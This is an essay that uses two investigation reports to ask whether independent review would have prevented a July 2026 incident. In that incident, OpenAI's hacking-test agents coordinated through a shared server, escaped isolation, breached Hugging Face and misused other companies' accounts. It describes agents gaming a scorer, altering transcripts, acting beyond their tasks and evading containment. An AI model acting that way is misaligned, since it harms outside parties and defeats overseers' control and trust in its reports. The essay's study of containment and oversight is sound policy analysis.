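No law required OpenAI to get permission for the July 2026 test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two reports published on August 26 describe the test in enough detail to ask whether review would have made a difference. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices.

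### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. As is usual in a dangerous-capability test, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment without direct internet access, but all the agents could fetch software from a shared internal server.

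Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave one another messages on the shared server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

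The agents appeared to be trying to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they inferred from a published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would also check how they obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But many agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

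Between July 11 and 13, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data, including four code repositories. They also misused accounts and computers belonging to customers of two other companies.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to look at the test again. On July 20, they found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and told the company. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the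 next day.

The outside investigators were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They read or had AI agents analyse about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or most of the earlier warning signs, so the evidence on those points comes mainly from OpenAI.

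### The protocol a board would have received

OpenAI had already paused the test once, in early July, after agents took control of the shared server. A protocol for restarting it on July 7 might have looked like this:

- **Purpose:** to measure the greatest hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Procedure:** start tens of thousands of agents on 898 tasks, some possibly impossible, and let some agents run for days.
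- **Safeguards removed:** the filters that block hacking, and the standard instructions that tell public models to stay within bounds.
- **Containment:** separate environments with no direct internet access, and one shared server for software.
- **Monitoring:** security software that watches the network, but no live monitoring of the agents' written reasoning.
- **Earlier problems:** agents reached the internet through the server in May and took control of it in June. Staff have rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws.
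- **Human participants:** none.
- **Risk to outsiders:** none expected, because the environments are isolated.

The last entry is a guess, since neither report describes an assessment of the risk to other companies.

### Would a reviewer have asked about other companies?

An ordinary US review board would have found no human participants and had no reason to look further. A board created for AI experiments would plausibly have asked how the experiment might affect other companies, because the plan involved running hacking agents with their safeguards removed. It could then have asked what the shared server was connected to. That question would have been important because, according to the reports, the server could fetch material from outside and became the agents' main route to the internet.

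It is unknown whether OpenAI would have told the review board enough. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had built a message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered. A protocol they wrote then might have described a faulty server and left out the agents' cooperation.

A board could also have asked for a safer way to get the same knowledge. The test included 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so a board would plausibly have asked OpenAI to check the unsolved tasks for this first. Removing all of them would have made the test less informative, because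 it was meant to find out whether a more capable model could solve some of them.

OpenAI later found that its standard instructions and software for public models made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. This preliminary result wasn't available in July, but a review board could still have asked why measuring hacking ability required removing the instructions to stay within bounds.

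### Would a small first group have shown the problem?

The reports suggest that a short wait would have been useful. Agents reached the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied. If OpenAI had started a few agents and watched them for a day, it would have had time to see this behaviour before launching more.

Whether it would have appeared in a small group is less certain. The investigators do not give the exact number of agents launched. If 20,000 were launched, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. A random group of eight would then have had a 39% chance of including at least one such agent, and a group of 100 a 99.8% chance. If 50,000 were launched, the chances would have been 18% and 91%.

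These figures assume that an agent would have behaved the same way in a smaller group, which is doubtful. Agents found the message board because others were using it, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They were also more likely to join if OpenAI let them work for longer. A small group with a short time limit might have probed the server without organising an attack. A first group would therefore plausibly have revealed attempts to get out, but it is unknown whether it would have revealed the cooperation that made the attack so large.

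OpenAI had already seen agents cooperate on this test in June, so a small first group would have helped only if someone had been required to act on the results.

### Which stopping rule would have fired?

Suppose the protocol had required OpenAI to stop if an agent left its environment, took control of a shared system or used an outsider's account without permission, and to restart only with the board's approval. That rule could have required a stop several times before the break-in on July 11.

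| Date | What happened | Days before the break-in | Would the rule have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials; an internal team saw some unauthorised internet access | 46 | Plausible, if the rule also covered training |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents using the shared server to communicate and reach other systems; staff let the test continue | 14 | Supported |
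| July 5 | Staff found that agents had administrator control of the server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7 | 6 | Supported |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | 3 | Unknown, because someone had to notice |

The June 27 alert is the clearest case, because with a rule fixed in advance, the decision to continue would not have been left to whoever was on call.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not check this claim. It is plausible, but the response in June showed that an alert alone would not have been enough.

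A monitoring committee would also have needed records that the agents could not change. At least 96 of the transcripts contained altered results, because agents had tested ways to deceive a scorer they imagined. The changes were small and obvious, and the investigators found no attempt to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts at tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts the investigators received, unless the monitors use other logs.

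A stop in June or early July would have delayed the July runs, but it might not have prevented the attack, because the board could have approved the restart. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, so a board that asked only whether OpenAI had repaired the server could have been satisfied. The agents then used a different flaw. To find the remaining danger, the board would have needed to ask for a test in which capable agents tried to break out of the repaired system while it was disconnected from the outside world.

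### What was Hugging Face owed?

Researchers who injure a trial volunteer normally tell them what happened, arrange treatment and check on them later. Hugging Face had to do most of this for itself. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reconstructed about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Commercial AI models were little help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers instead. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

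A reasonable follow-up plan would have given Hugging Face:

- immediate notice, with a contact at OpenAI who could answer technical questions
- a full list of what the agents had read, copied or changed
- deletion of the copies, once investigators no longer needed them
- payment for the repairs
- later checks for misuse of the stolen credentials.

The reports support only part of this. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the two incidents, nine days after the break-in. A duty to check every batch of runs for contact with outsiders would plausibly have shortened the delay. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its programme for cyber defenders, which could help with a future attack. Neither report says whether OpenAI paid for the repairs. The owners of the other accounts that agents misused would have needed notice too.

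The public was arguably owed a fuller investigation. The outside investigators had six days on site, but The Decoder reports that METR has said an investigation tracing such behaviour to its causes in training could take weeks or months. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI also refused to give the state detailed information about all its known incidents.

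### The case that review would have changed nothing

OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack surprised her. She studies these risks, so a committee reading a short protocol probably would not have expected it either.

The test was also meant to be isolated, and a review board could not have known about flaws that the server's maker had not found. Similarly, the reviewers who approved the TGN1412 drug trial in London had reassuring data about a danger they did not understand.

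There was also a good reason to approve the test. OpenAI needed to know what its models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them, and a cautious board could have delayed that work. The agents' habits had developed in earlier training runs, and OpenAI found only afterwards that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of those runs. A board that reviewed tests but not training would have been too late to change those habits.

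### The case that it would have helped

The reply is that the board only needed to ask who could be harmed if the isolation failed, which did not require predicting the flaw, the message board or the agents' interest in a scorer. For agents that can break into computers and have had their safeguards removed, those at risk include any company with systems on the internet.

That answer justifies precautions that work against many methods. OpenAI could have stocked the server with software in advance and then disconnected it from the outside. It could have started with fewer agents and required staff to stop the test after a serious alert. After the attack, OpenAI blocked outgoing connections from the research environment and later removed the server from it, so stronger isolation was technically possible, though it would have made some research less convenient because some experiments needed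 to browse the internet or install new software.

By July, the board would also have had warning signs to consider. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, but OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

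The argument for review is therefore much stronger for the July 7 restart than for the original test. A board that saw the plan before May would have had only a general reason for caution, and might well have approved it. On July 7, it would also have known about the incidents of May and June. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any trial of the repaired server against agents like those that had defeated the old one. Requiring such a trial might have delayed the test by days or weeks, which would have been much less harmful than another escape. But the board would have had to read the incident records itself instead of relying on OpenAI's summary.
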